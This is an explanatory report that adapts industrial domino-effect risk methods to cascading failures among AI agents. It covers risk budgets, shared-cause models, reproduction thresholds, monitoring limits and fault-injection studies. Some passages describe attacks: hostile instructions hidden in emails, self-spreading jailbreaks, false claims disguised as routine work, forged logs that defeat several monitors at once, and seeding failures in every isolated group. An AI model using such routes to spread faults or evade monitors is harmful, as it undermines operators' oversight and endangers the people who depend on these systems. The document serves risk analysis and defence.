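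The operators could also weaken the links between agents. If they halved the escalation probability to 0.05, each agent could have 0.00083 failures of its own. Which route is cheaper would depend on the cost of making an agent reliable and the cost of making the others check what it sends them.

The group has five possible starting points, so a first failure occurs 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. The table divides these failures by how far they spread.

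| Other operators that fail | Combinations for each starting point | Share of first failures | Times a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.61% | 0.00328 | 305 years |
| 1 | 4 | 29.16% | 0.00146 | 690 years |
| 2 | 6 | 4.86% | 0.000243 | 4,100 years |
| 3 | 4 | 0.36% | 0.000018 | 56,000 years |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0000005 | 2 million years |

Roughly a third of first failures spread to at least one other operator, which happens about 0.0017 times a year. Coupling makes some failures larger but does not change the number of first failures, so a regulator who counted only incidents would see the same number with or without the links.

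The table gives only frequencies, so completing the calculation would require estimating the harm from each of the 16 combinations. If five hospitals lost their scheduling agents on the same day, patients could not simply go to another hospital, and the harm might be much more than five times that of a single failure. The frequency of 0.0000005 might then matter more than it seems to.

### Charging the source or the receiver

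In this example, an operator gets 0.0014 whether it counts the failures it receives from others or those it causes in them, because the five systems are identical. In practice, some systems will mostly cause failures and others will mostly receive them.

Suppose instead that only operator A's failures spread, perhaps because the other four all use its agent to make bookings. If the receivers carry the added risk, each of the four has a total of 0.0011 and must reduce its own failures to 0.0009. Operator A is within its budget and does not need to change anything. If the source carries the risk, A's total is 0.0014 and it must reduce its failures to about 0.00071, while the other four need no changes.

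Counting failures that spread against the source's budget puts the burden on the company that can prevent the first failure, and gives it a reason to limit what its agent can do to others. However, the four receivers would still each fail about 0.00107 times a year, slightly over the budget of 0.001. Counting these failures against the receivers' budgets keeps each receiver within the limit. If the budget exists to protect the people who depend on a system, those people presumably care how often it fails, not where the failure began.

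Each choice also creates a bad incentive. If the failures a company exports don't count against it, it has little reason to prevent them, and its neighbours may have no power over it. If imported failures don't count against the receiver, it may save money by dropping its checks on incoming messages, which would raise the escalation probability and the number of failures counted against the source. The regulator could count these failures in full against both, which would give both a reason to prevent them, but the operators' figures would then add up to more than the group's total. In the original five-operator example, they would add up to 0.009 failures a year when the true figure is 0.007.

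Part of the difficulty is that the escalation probability depends on both companies. Necci divides it into three parts: how much damage the first accident can do to its surroundings, how much of this reaches the target, and how well the target withstands it. A regulator could use this division to split the charge. The source would pay for the effect its failures would have on a standard, reasonably protected neighbour, and the receiver would pay for any extra risk that comes from being weaker than that standard. This would require agreement on what a standard neighbour is, which is easier for storage tanks than for AI agents.

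Necci also describes work by Reniers and colleagues that applies game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, to investments in domino prevention. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation for one company can give the wrong answer because its investment changes what its neighbours choose to do. The company may gain more than it expected if its neighbours also invest, or less if they rely on its investment instead of making their own.

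### National practice

In France, according to the technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the hazard study for a site that needs authorisation must list accidents at neighbouring sites as possible triggers. So the duty to describe the danger, at least, falls on the site that could be affected. The operator may choose its method but must describe and justify it.

For wind turbines, Flanders puts the duty on the source. Anyone who wants a permit for a turbine above 300 kilowatts must submit a safety study that meets the government's risk criteria. The study must include indirect risk, meaning harm to people when a piece of the turbine hits an installation containing dangerous substances and makes it fail. The turbine is usually built after the chemical plant, so the rule also protects the plant from having its risk figures raised by someone else's project.

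In the Italian integrated area study that Marrazzo describes, analysts estimate the risk from every source in an area, recalculate the accident frequencies to allow for domino effects and combine the results on a map. Authorities use it for emergency plans, decisions about building and public information. The procedure proposed by Marrazzo and Ricchiuti does not specify whether the source or the receiver should count a domino scenario. An area study doesn't need to settle this because it estimates the total risk at each place, but someone still has to decide who must reduce the risk if the total is too high.

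The Netherlands has a numerical limit on risk, and its history is a warning about group budgets, which limit the combined risk of several activities. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the national calculation method by the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, gives the limit as a one-in-a-million chance of death per year from each activity. Plans in the 1980s also included a limit of one in 100,000 for all activities together. In practice, officials assumed that nobody was exposed to more than ten sources of risk, so they checked only the limit for each activity. Later law kept only the limit for each activity, and the risks of different activities are no longer added together.

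The Dutch limit per activity shows how a limit on total risk can be dropped when a simpler limit seems to guarantee it, though it does not by itself settle which company should count an explosion that begins at one plant and ends at another. The assumption of ten sources was perhaps sensible for people living near chemical plants. But a person whose bank, employer, doctor and council all use AI agents might depend on far more than ten agents, so a limit for each one would be a poor guide to that person's total risk.

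### How established the calculation is

Domino calculations are well developed in research but not yet a routine part of safety work. Article 9 does not itself require calculating a domino frequency. In 2009, inspectors listed including domino effects in risk analysis among their open difficulties. In 2012, Landucci and colleagues wrote that no well accepted approach existed.

According to Necci, professionals usually left domino effects out of their risk assessments because the calculations needed computing power that had only recently become easy to get. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle, but Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) still found in their historical review, *Domino effects in chemical factories and clusters*, that the calculations behind planning decisions often ignored these effects. Dutch inspectors have a simpler tool from 2003 that gives safe distances between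 installations, based on a limited number of accidents and types of substance. It can show whether two plants are too close without calculating an accident frequency.

How much domino effects add to risk in general is also uncertain. Cozzani and colleagues reported substantial changes to the risk figures in their case studies and argued that assessments should include domino effects. But a large study of the industrial area at Ravenna, Italy, published in 1995, found that domino effects within sites were negligible and that the road transport of dangerous substances mattered more. Both results can be right, because the effect depends on what stands next to what. An operator therefore needs at least a rough calculation to find out whether it can leave domino effects out.

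### What could supply the number for AI

Engineers estimate the escalation probability from physics and from formulas fitted to past damage. Necci's three parts suggest where a comparable probability for AI might come from.

Permissions limit the damage a failing agent can do to others. If agent A can read a shared calendar but cannot change it, the probability that A passes on a failure by changing the calendar is zero. Permissions are written down and a program can check them, so they could serve as a first screening, as distance does for tanks. They are less useful for estimating how likely a permitted action is to go wrong, because permission to send messages covers harmful messages as well as harmless ones.

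How much of a failure reaches the next system depends on the controls in between, such as a person who approves payments, a limit on the number of orders per hour or a filter that rejects badly formed data. These correspond roughly to blast walls and sprinklers in an industrial plant. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the effect of emergency response on domino effects*, found that including safety barriers and the emergency response lowered the estimated probability of a domino effect in a coal gasification example by a factor of about ten. An estimate for AI could be too high by a similar factor if it ignored the human approver, and too low if it assumed the approver reads every request carefully.

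The last part is how readily the receiving system acts on a bad message, which depends on how much it trusts the sender. Testers can measure this by fault injection, which means deliberately feeding a system errors and counting how often it fails. If 10 of 100 injected errors cause a severe failure, the estimated probability is 0.1, with a range of about 0.05 to 0.18 due to chance alone. If none do, the true probability could still be as high as 0.03. Showing that it is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 tests without a severe failure.

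These ranges allow only for chance and assume that the injected errors resemble those that would occur in use, but testers tend to inject errors they have thought of. The properties of steel are fairly stable, and engineers can use results from one tank for similar tanks elsewhere, but an AI agent may behave differently after its provider updates the model or its deployer changes the instructions, so a test result might be valid for only a few weeks.

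RIVM notes that the Dutch method leaves out sabotage and terrorism because their probability is hard to estimate and can change from year to year. It adds that one could count them as part of the country's risk of attack rather than the company's safety risk. AI operators could exclude attacks too, but they would leave out a large part of the danger. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, and can keep trying until an attempt works. A probability measured with accidental errors is of little use for predicting how the agent would do against someone who chooses the errors.

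The measurement also requires access to both systems. Swuste and colleagues report that chemical companies are quick to treat information about external domino effects as confidential. Researchers have proposed a "cluster council" for industrial areas, where independent members handle the confidential information and company representatives discuss the rest. Two AI companies could let a similar body test their agents against each other, so neither company has to show the other its instructions or logs.

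### How wrong the number could be

Engineers have studied blast damage to tanks for decades and still disagree about how likely it is. Necci lists formulas from several research groups for the probability that a blast damages different kinds of equipment. For a pressurised vessel and a blast of 30 kilopascals, one formula gives about 0.25% and another about 25%. For ordinary storage tanks at atmospheric pressure, the three listed formulas agree much better, giving between 65% and 90%. The gap for pressurised vessels makes it doubtful that anyone could soon estimate the equivalent probability for AI agents to within a few percentage points.

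The size of the error matters more for some results than for others. The next table repeats the five-operator example with three escalation probabilities.

| Escalation probability | Failures per operator a year | Own failures allowed within a budget of 0.001 | All five fail about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00104 | 0.00096 | 20 billion years |
| 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.00071 | 2 million years |
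| 0.3 | 0.0022 | 0.00045 | 25,000 years |

If the operators believe that the escalation probability is 0.1 and it is really 0.3, each system fails about 1.6 times as often as expected. That error is serious, but an ordinary safety margin could cover it. All five systems fail together 81 times as often as expected, because the formula multiplies by the escalation probability four times. The formula is therefore least reliable for the largest accidents, which a regulator would most want to know about.

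The frequency of the first failure is just as hard to obtain. Landucci and colleagues could take theirs from a Dutch handbook that gives standard leak rates per metre of pipeline, but no comparable handbook exists for AI agents. To show by observation alone that an agent has fewer than 0.001 severe failures a year, an operator would need about 3,000 years of use without a severe failure. Running 3,000 copies for a year would not count as 3,000 separate trials, because one flaw could affect every copy.

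An inaccurate figure can still be useful if everyone calculates it in the same way. RIVM says that the Dutch method is not suitable for predicting the heat or gas concentration at a particular place in a built-up area, but can be used to set safety distances consistently. The Dutch rules fix the failure frequencies and the software, partly so that different analysts get similar answers and partly so that people argue about the method nationally and not over every permit. The drawback is that the ministry does not always adopt new findings straight away, because they could upset existing land-use plans. Chemical plants can perhaps tolerate this delay, but a fixed table of escalation probabilities for AI agents would go out of date much sooner.

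For AI, the calculation might therefore be most useful for comparing options. An operator that is unsure whether a link has a probability of 0.05 or 0.2 may still be confident that requiring approval would halve it. It could rank its links in this way and start with the worst, without defending the absolute numbers.

### Risk budgets for AI

Counting the risk from coupling against a budget requires someone to set that budget. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. They did not set a maximum frequency of severe harm, as the Dutch limit does. It is unclear whether any AI developer or regulator has since adopted such a figure, so in 2026 the 0.001 in the example has no confirmed equivalent in practice.

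Setting a limit would require deciding what counts as a severe failure and how often society should accept one, and someone would have to be able to check whether operators were meeting it. A yearly limit would also be much stricter per request for busy systems. An agent that handles a million requests a year would have to fail severely no more than once in a billion requests to stay within a limit of 0.001 severe failures a year.

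Regulators could limit how much coupling adds to each system's own failures, even before they agree on an absolute budget. In the five-operator example, coupling multiplies each operator's failures by 1.4, whether its own failure rate is 0.001 or 0.1 a year. A rule could cap this ratio at, say, 1.1, which the operators could meet by cutting the escalation probability to 0.025. The operators would still need to estimate that probability, but not how often a severe failure begins.

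However, the ratio would not control the worst accidents, because it is 1.4 whether or not the four escalations are independent. If they are independent, all five operators fail together once in 2 million years. If a shared defect means that either all four neighbours fail or none does, with the same probability of 0.1, all five fail together once in 2,000 years.

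## Theoretical models of shared causes and fast spread

The domino formula starts with one failure and calculates which others follow, so it cannot represent a defect in a shared foundation model that makes several systems fail at once. Reliability engineers face the same problem with back-up pumps and generators, and one of their standard tools for it is the beta-factor model.

### The beta-factor model

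The model divides each unit's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) strikes every unit at once, and the rest affect that unit alone. If a unit fails λ (lambda) times a year in total, then:

**failures of one unit alone = (1 − β) × λ**

**failures of all units together = β × λ**

The second line does not contain the number of units, so adding back-ups cannot reduce it. Suppose an AI agent misses one faulty invoice in 100, and a company adds a second agent to check the same invoices. If the two make mistakes independently, both miss one faulty invoice in 10,000. If β is 0.1, both miss about one in 925. A third agent would barely help, because the shared misses alone amount to one in 1,000.

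The five-operator example assumes 0.001 failures per agent a year and an escalation probability of 0.1. If β is also 0.1, a shared cause takes down all five agents 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Failures that start in a single agent fall to 0.0009 per agent a year, and one of these spreads to all four others about once in 2.2 million years. Shared causes therefore take down all five agents about 220 times as often as chains do. Yet each operator's total is 0.00136 failures a year, slightly less than the 0.0014 without shared causes, so an operator that checked only its own risk budget would notice nothing wrong.

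With ten operators, a failure has to spread to nine others at once, and the chain frequency falls to once in 110 billion years, while the shared-cause frequency stays at once in 10,000 years.

These chain figures are based on the usual simplification that failures stop spreading after one step. In the fourth column of the next table, failures can keep spreading, and each failed agent has one chance, again with probability 0.1, to bring down each agent that is still working.

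| Operators | All fail from a shared cause | All fail in a one-step chain | All fail if failures can be passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | once in 10,000 years | once in 2.2 million years | once in 27,000 years |
| 10 | once in 10,000 years | once in 110 billion years | once in 17,000 years |

A shared cause is still the most likely way to lose all five, but by a factor of less than three instead of 220. Longer chains also become more frequent as the group grows, because each failed agent can bring down nine others instead of four. Engineers can often stop the calculation after one step because few tanks stand within reach of one another. Agents that all exchange messages are all within reach of one another, and in this example the one-step formula understates the worst cascade by a factor of about 80.

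The β of 0.1 is invented, like the other numbers, and could be much higher for agents with the same foundation model and similar instructions. The model also assumes that a shared defect affects every operator or none, whereas a real defect might appear only in Spanish text or very long documents and affect three operators out of five.

### Agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a similar idea for large numbers of agents. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in their own names. They describe the monograph as preliminary, and all its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real deployments.

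Chapter 2 considers a fleet, a population of agents that run on one foundation model. Each agent's harm in an episode of work has two parts, one from a shared failure that hits the whole fleet and one specific to that agent. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm across the worst few per cent of episodes.

In the paper's example, the shared failure occurs in 3% of episodes and adds 1 unit of harm to the average agent. The agents' own failures add 0.15 on average. In a large fleet these separate failures even out, so they add about 0.15 in nearly every episode. The worst 5% of episodes therefore consist of the 3% with a shared failure and another 2% without one. Average harm in the worst 5% is 0.6 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.18 across all episodes. Without the shared failure, it would approach 0.15 as the fleet grew. In a simulation of 2,048 agents,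 the figure levelled off at 0.752. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation uses the same assumptions as the theorem, so it is not evidence about real agents.

The result requires that agents' own failures are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the shared failure is rarer than the tail being averaged, here the worst 5% of episodes. Independence is doubtful for agents that react to one another, so Nagaraj and Lee also let each agent take on some fraction of its peers' average harm. If the fraction is 0.5, harm doubles, both on average and in the worst episodes. Without a shared failure, this interaction still raises average harm, but the worst episodes of a large fleet are no worse than the rest.

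The result changes if agents copy one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which the agents share no model, prompt or tool. The copying fraction is 0.1 normally and 0.6 in the 3% of episodes with stress. The worst 5% of episodes then average about 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. Splitting the agents into 16 groups reduces this gap from 0.12 to about 0.02, but only if stress hits each group independently, which would not happen in a market panic.

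A domino group based only on shared foundation models would miss this kind of coupling, but it is uncertain whether the coupling exists. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee that repeated a study of herding among financial professionals with language models as the subjects. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the people, so they herded less. The theorem assumes that models herd more under stress, which nobody has yet tested.

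### When chains die out

Whether a chain stays small depends mainly on the reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. For AI systems it is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. In the five-operator example it is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The first failure causes 0.4 others on average, those cause 0.16, then 0.064, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is:

**1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7**

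This is an upper limit, because in such a small group some of the agents that could fail have already done so. The exact figure is about 1.5. With ten operators and the same links, the reproduction number is 0.9, and an average of three operators fail in each chain, counting the first. If the reproduction number is above one, each generation of failures is larger than the last, and the chain can grow until something stops it.

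*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that start other agents. It counts only the new agents that receive authority to act. The others stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them from doing harm outside it. Suppose each agent with authority starts eight helpers and gives authority to one in 20. The reproduction number is 0.4, and the expected number of agents with authority never exceeds 1.7. If each gives authority to one in four, the reproduction number is 2 and the chain of agents may never end. Making each agent less likely to fail cannot then remove the risk, because the number of agents has no limit. An operator can therefore let agents start many helpers if few of them receive authority to act. The formula assumes that all agents behave alike. The paper also describes a form of escrow that can keep risk below a set bound even when the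 reproduction number is above one.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far a chain of failures could spread when the reproduction number is above the threshold. They assume a very large fleet with random links, each of which passes on a failure independently with the same probability. A large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents if the reproduction number is 1.2, 64% if it is 1.6 and 80% if it is 2. Some chains still die out by luck, about one in five when the number is 2. If the operator divides the fleet into 16 groups with no links between them, a single outbreak can reach at most 5% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker could get round this by starting a failure in every group.

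They also warn against checking only one kind of link. In their example, technical links such as shared passwords give a reproduction number of 0.8, so an audit of those links would find the fleet safe. But agents can also persuade one another to take a harmful action. If persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak is possible. This assumes that a persuaded agent can pass the failure on through both technical links and persuasion. If it can only persuade others, the chain dies out, because 0.8 and 0.4 are both below one.

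### Faults between software changes

The average number of links does not determine the threshold on its own. Russo (2026) shows why in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, using the example of AI agents that write code. Russo treats each proposed change to a shared codebase as a unit and links two changes if they are open at the same time and modify the same file.

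If every change has links to four others, a fault that arrives at one can spread along three more links, so it keeps spreading if it crosses more than one link in three. If instead half the changes have eight links and half have none, the average is still four, but a fault that crosses a link always arrives at a change with seven other links, and the threshold falls to one in seven. A network whose links are concentrated in some of its changes can therefore be much more vulnerable than its average number of links suggests.

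Russo calculated this threshold for 2,731 public codebases with 33,105 changes by coding agents. In 13 of them, a fault could keep spreading even if it crossed fewer than one link in 20, and these 13 contained 42.5% of all the changes. Unlike Nagaraj and Lee's figures, these come from actual records, but they measure only the opportunity for faults to spread. Two changes can edit the same file without affecting each other, for instance if one only corrects a comment. Faults can also pass between changes that share no file. The real probability of a fault crossing a link is unknown, so Russo cannot say whether faults are spreading in these codebases.

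Russo's hypothetical example also shows how to distinguish a chain from a shared cause by checking whether undoing the first error corrects the later ones. One agent edits a billing program and wrongly leaves out the last day of each period. A second agent adds a function that counts the days, finds that its test disagrees with the first agent's code, and changes its own function to match, so that it counts 30 days in March. Undoing the first change doesn't correct the second, because the error has been copied. If several changes had failed their tests because of the first agent's mistake, repairing it would have fixed them all.

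An investigator can repair the suspected source and see which failures remain. The same test might work for a foundation model. If its provider corrects a defect and the customers' systems recover, the model was a shared cause. If some systems still give wrong answers, perhaps because they stored the model's earlier answers or trained on them, the fault has spread.

### Adding links and mixing models

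Running agents on different models seems an obvious remedy for shared causes. Nagaraj and Lee expect it to slow chains too, because an attack written against one model often fails against another. They are less confident that it would stop persuasion, because an argument that fits a task could work on any model doing that task.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) reports a different result in a study of how preferences for one strategy over another pass between agents that evaluate one another's work. For agents running a mixture of models, it estimates a spectral radius of 1.296. The spectral radius is the growth factor per round in a network whose links differ in strength, and a value above one means the preference spreads and grows. The preference died away among agents that all used the same model, but those agents were connected in a chain, which may explain part of the difference. The estimate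 also comes from four runs and concerns preferences, which may travel differently from faults. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that mixing models always contains a cascade, since mixing might reduce shared failures and make some chains worse.

Adding links between agents also has mixed effects. An agent that takes a majority vote among its neighbours needs enough of them for the vote to be reliable, but each neighbour is another route for a false claim. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) proves that some kinds of network cannot have both enough links for reliable votes and few enough to limit the spread of false claims. The reliability part of the proof assumes that neighbours' answers are independent. If the neighbours share a foundation model, extra votes improve reliability less, which weakens the case for adding links.

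The same paper shows that more links do not increase spread if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among them. In the ten-operator example, the reproduction number rose from 0.4 to 0.9 because every new link had the same 0.1 probability of passing on a failure. If each agent instead divided the same influence among nine neighbours, the probability per link would fall to about 0.044 and the reproduction number would still be 0.4. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the task. A person's AI assistant may send one request however many shops it could ask, while a fault in a shared announcement goes to everyone.

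*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) models how claims made by one agent prompt others to revise, contradict or build on them. It describes cascades that run close to the threshold but stay finite, because agents, communication and the amount of text a model can handle are all limited. These limits would also eventually stop a chain of failures, though perhaps only after it had reached most of the system.

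### The race between spread and response

A slow response does much more harm above the threshold than below it, where the chain dies out anyway. If each failure causes two more one minute later, there are 2 new failures in the first minute, 4 in the second, and 1,024 in the tenth. A team that takes ten minutes to respond faces 2,047 failures in total, including the original one. Responding in five minutes cuts the total to 63, about a thirtieth as many.

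The number of steps that fit into the response time matters more than the number of minutes. In the hydrogen pipeline example, the nearest ammonia tank would have lasted about 16 minutes in the fire, so a crew that arrived after ten could have prevented even the first step. If AI agents pass on a failure once a second, a ten-minute response leaves room for 600 steps. At a reproduction number of 1.02, the 600th step alone would cause about 145,000 new failures if there were enough agents, whereas at 0.98 the chain would die out. Fast systems therefore have little room for error near a reproduction number of one, and measures that keep it below one in advance are more useful than a quick response team.

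In chapter 4, Nagaraj and Lee express this race as a condition for a single agent whose behaviour is drifting towards a limit. Detecting the drift and reacting to it must take less time than the drift takes to reach the limit. Their example is a trading agent that would reach its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. A monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. Because each check gives only weak evidence and the monitor must avoid false alarms, it needs about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds, to detect the drift reliably. That leaves plenty of time to react. If the monitor checked once a second with the same accuracy per check, it would need 35 seconds and would be too late.

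This calculation assumes that the drift is steady, that the intervention stops it completely, and that the monitors can detect the harmful behaviour. A monitor that counts how many files a coding agent deletes, for example, would miss an agent that deletes the usual number but chooses the wrong ones.

More monitors help only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five monitors reduces the error variance to 44% of a single monitor's, and adding more cannot reduce it below 30%. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same log, so a single forged log causes all five to fail. This is a common-mode failure in the safeguard, which engineers would want to include in β.

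### Monitoring and irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm. Their examples include an executed trade, a payment that has left the bank and a deleted production database. They model such an event as arriving at random at a constant rate, so the probability that it happens within a given period is:

**probability = 1 − e^(−rate × time)**

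At a rate of 0.01 a year, the probability over ten years is about 9.5%, regardless of the number of monitors or the speed of response. Lowering it requires lowering the rate, by taking away the agent's ability to make the payment or delete the database.

The conclusion follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's explicit assumption that the rate depends only on what the agent is able to do, and that nothing done while the agent is running can change the rate. Their simulation finds the same probability for every monitoring policy because it has this assumption built in. They defend the assumption by pointing out that the event takes no time, so a monitor can detect it only after it has happened.

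That defence is convincing for a harmful action that comes without warning, but weaker if the agent behaves oddly first. Suppose an agent reads a malicious email at noon and sends a payment at 12:20. A monitor that noticed odd behaviour at 12:05 could suspend the agent and prevent the payment. Nagaraj and Lee's assumption rules this out because it does not allow an intervention to change the rate.

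Some evidence suggests that warning signs exist. For *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky runs of groups of 12 to 15 agents. They trained a program to follow the content of the messages and the pattern of who influenced whom. The pattern became unusual several rounds before any message was openly harmful. The researchers produced the risky runs themselves, so the warnings may be less clear in real use. A few rounds between agents might also last only seconds.

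Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring becomes useful if an irreversible action takes time to complete. A bank could, for example, hold an agent's payments for an hour or require a person to confirm them. They count these delays as prevention because someone has to design them into the system beforehand. They therefore disagree with supporters of monitoring less than it seems, and both could recommend the same delay. But the delay would achieve nothing unless someone was watching during it, and monitoring alone may come too late.

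Chapter 2 applies similar reasoning to a fleet of agents. It assumes that monitoring takes effect only after an irreversible action, and that a shared failure makes such actions more likely among the agents exposed to it. With every agent exposed, harm in the worst 5% of episodes averages 0.304 units. Neither better monitoring nor a larger fleet changes this. Exposing only half of the agents reduces it to 0.157, and so does a preventive measure that halves the extra probability of a harmful action. A company could halve exposure by giving a new version of the model to only half its agents at first, though the benefit would last only until it updated the rest.

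### What the models can and cannot settle

The models are most useful for showing which precautions affect which kind of failure. The next table shows the effect of making one change at a time to the five-operator example, which starts with β at 0.1 and failures able to spread from agent to agent.

| Change | All five fail from a shared cause | All five fail in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | once in 10,000 years | once in 27,000 years |
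| Halve the escalation probability to 0.05 | once in 10,000 years | once in 350,000 years |
| Halve β to 0.05 | once in 20,000 years | once in 26,000 years |
| Halve each operator's total failures | once in 20,000 years | once in 55,000 years |

Approvals, filters and tighter permissions mostly reduce the escalation probability, while using different models or staggering updates should lower β. The last row is probably too optimistic about shared causes, because in the beta-factor model shared-cause failures fall in proportion to all other failures. An operator that corrects its own instructions may not fix defects in the foundation model.

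These comparisons hold for a wide range of numbers, but whether there is a serious problem depends on the actual values. No model here shows whether AI systems in use are above the threshold. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models harmful behaviour among agents as an epidemic and finds, like the other models, that cascades have a finite expected size below a reproduction number of one. It adds that shared causes, repeated contact, limited capacity and controls on what agents may do can all shift the threshold. Operators therefore need to estimate the reproduction number for each deployment, and cannot take it from a test of how often one agent harms the next.

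The average number of further failures that each failure directly causes is difficult to estimate, even with good records. Suppose an operator logs 100 failures and finds that they directly caused 90 others. The estimate is 0.9, but because of chance alone the true value could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.1, so the operator cannot tell whether it is above the threshold of 1. Severe failures are far too rare to provide 100 cases, so the operator would have to use minor faults and hope that severe ones spread in the same way.

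Nagaraj and Lee point out that failures can rise together because of a shared cause, a chain of failures, or agents copying one another, and that overall figures cannot distinguish these explanations. They suggest changing which agents can contact each other and observing what happens to the failures. Russo's test of repairing the source could help with individual incidents.

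## Experiments on how faults spread between AI agents

Few operators will ever record enough severe failures to learn how they spread. Many faults are also too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore use fault injection. They put a fault, a false claim or a hostile instruction into one agent in a small group, let the group carry on working, and count how many of the other agents take it up or how often the group's final result is wrong.

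The first studies, in 2024, were about text that spreads itself. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt infection* (2024) examined hostile instructions that pass from one language model to another. In the Agent Smith experiments, which *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* summarises, agents that could process images met in random pairs and passed on a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Some of these attacks relied on a shared memory that stored exact copies of incoming text and images. Because the software made the copies, the attacker did not have to persuade any agent to do so, as Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues note in *Mind Viruses* (2026). Researchers have since studied agents that pass content on in ordinary messages, and mistakes that spread unintentionally.

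### How far one false statement travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked a single false statement through groups of agents in six popular frameworks (software packages for connecting agents). They described each group as a network of one-way links, in which a link from one agent to another means that the second reads the first's output. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, into the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. An agent counted as having adopted the statement if its output repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks every agent adopted it, even in some groups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

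How fast the statement spread depended on how the agents were linked. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. In a star, where a central agent hands out the work, it spread quickly to the others once the central agent adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly all of them within three steps.

In two star-shaped systems, a false statement reached every agent when it began with the central agent, but when it began with an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. An authority looking for domino groups among AI agents could therefore start with the agents that assign work, much as the Seveso III Directive puts heavier duties on sites that hold larger quantities of dangerous substances.

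Xie and colleagues also estimated how likely an agent was to adopt the statement from one neighbour in one round of messages.

| Arrangement | Chance of adoption per link and round | Agents with the statement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 100% |
| Layers, each passing work to the next | 0.92 | 92% |
| Layers that also exchange messages sideways | 0.85 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 98% |

The mesh has the lowest chance per link, yet almost every agent adopts the statement because each one receives it from several others. An agent with four neighbours that already have the statement would have an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴) of adopting it in the next round. Agents almost never dropped the statement after adopting it, with an estimated chance of at most 2.5% per round.

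These high rates depend on how the researchers introduced the falsehood. When they sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted few or none of the final results in every setting but one, where it corrupted 47%. Disguising the claim as a normal part of the work corrupted between 77% and 100% of results in five frameworks, and between 32% and 52% in the sixth. Accidental errors that arrive by message may therefore spread much less than errors did in the experiment with standing instructions, but a competent attacker could corrupt about as many results as that experiment did.

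### Other kinds of fault

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 kinds of fault into three existing systems, running each with both GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT passes work along a fixed sequence of agents that write software. In Table-Critic, a judge checks answers to questions about tables and can send them back for correction. Camel pairs two agents that shop in a simulated online store. The researchers measured the share of tasks that a system solved without a fault and still solved with one.

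When the plan could not work, MetaGPT still completed 44% of those tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic still completed more than 89%. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's correction loop for the difference, but the two systems also did different jobs, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. Testing both designs on the same questions would give a cleaner comparison.

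Some faults did little harm. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its tasks when the researchers duplicated its messages, sent them in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents, because ordinary program code filters out repeated and unwanted messages. Faults in meaning did much more harm. When an agent's instructions told it to trust another agent unconditionally, MetaGPT's score fell as low as zero.

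### Fewer links

Removing links between agents would be the nearest equivalent to putting distance between plants. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested this directly on 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and removed links at random until only a chain remained. The error made the group's answer wrong most often when all the agents could talk to each other, and the chain reduced this effect by up to 19%.

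A hierarchy of agents can withstand faults better than some other structures. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) tested six systems on four tasks. Faulty agents lowered performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy where one agent ranked above two others that also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

Chains did well in the test with 500 questions but badly in the other experiments. The false statement in Xie and colleagues' experiment travelled the whole length of a chain, and MetaGPT, also a sequence, was easy to break. The studies measured different things, but there is probably also a real trade-off. An agent in a chain receives fewer errors but no second opinion that could correct them. The earlier an error enters the chain, the more agents it can reach.

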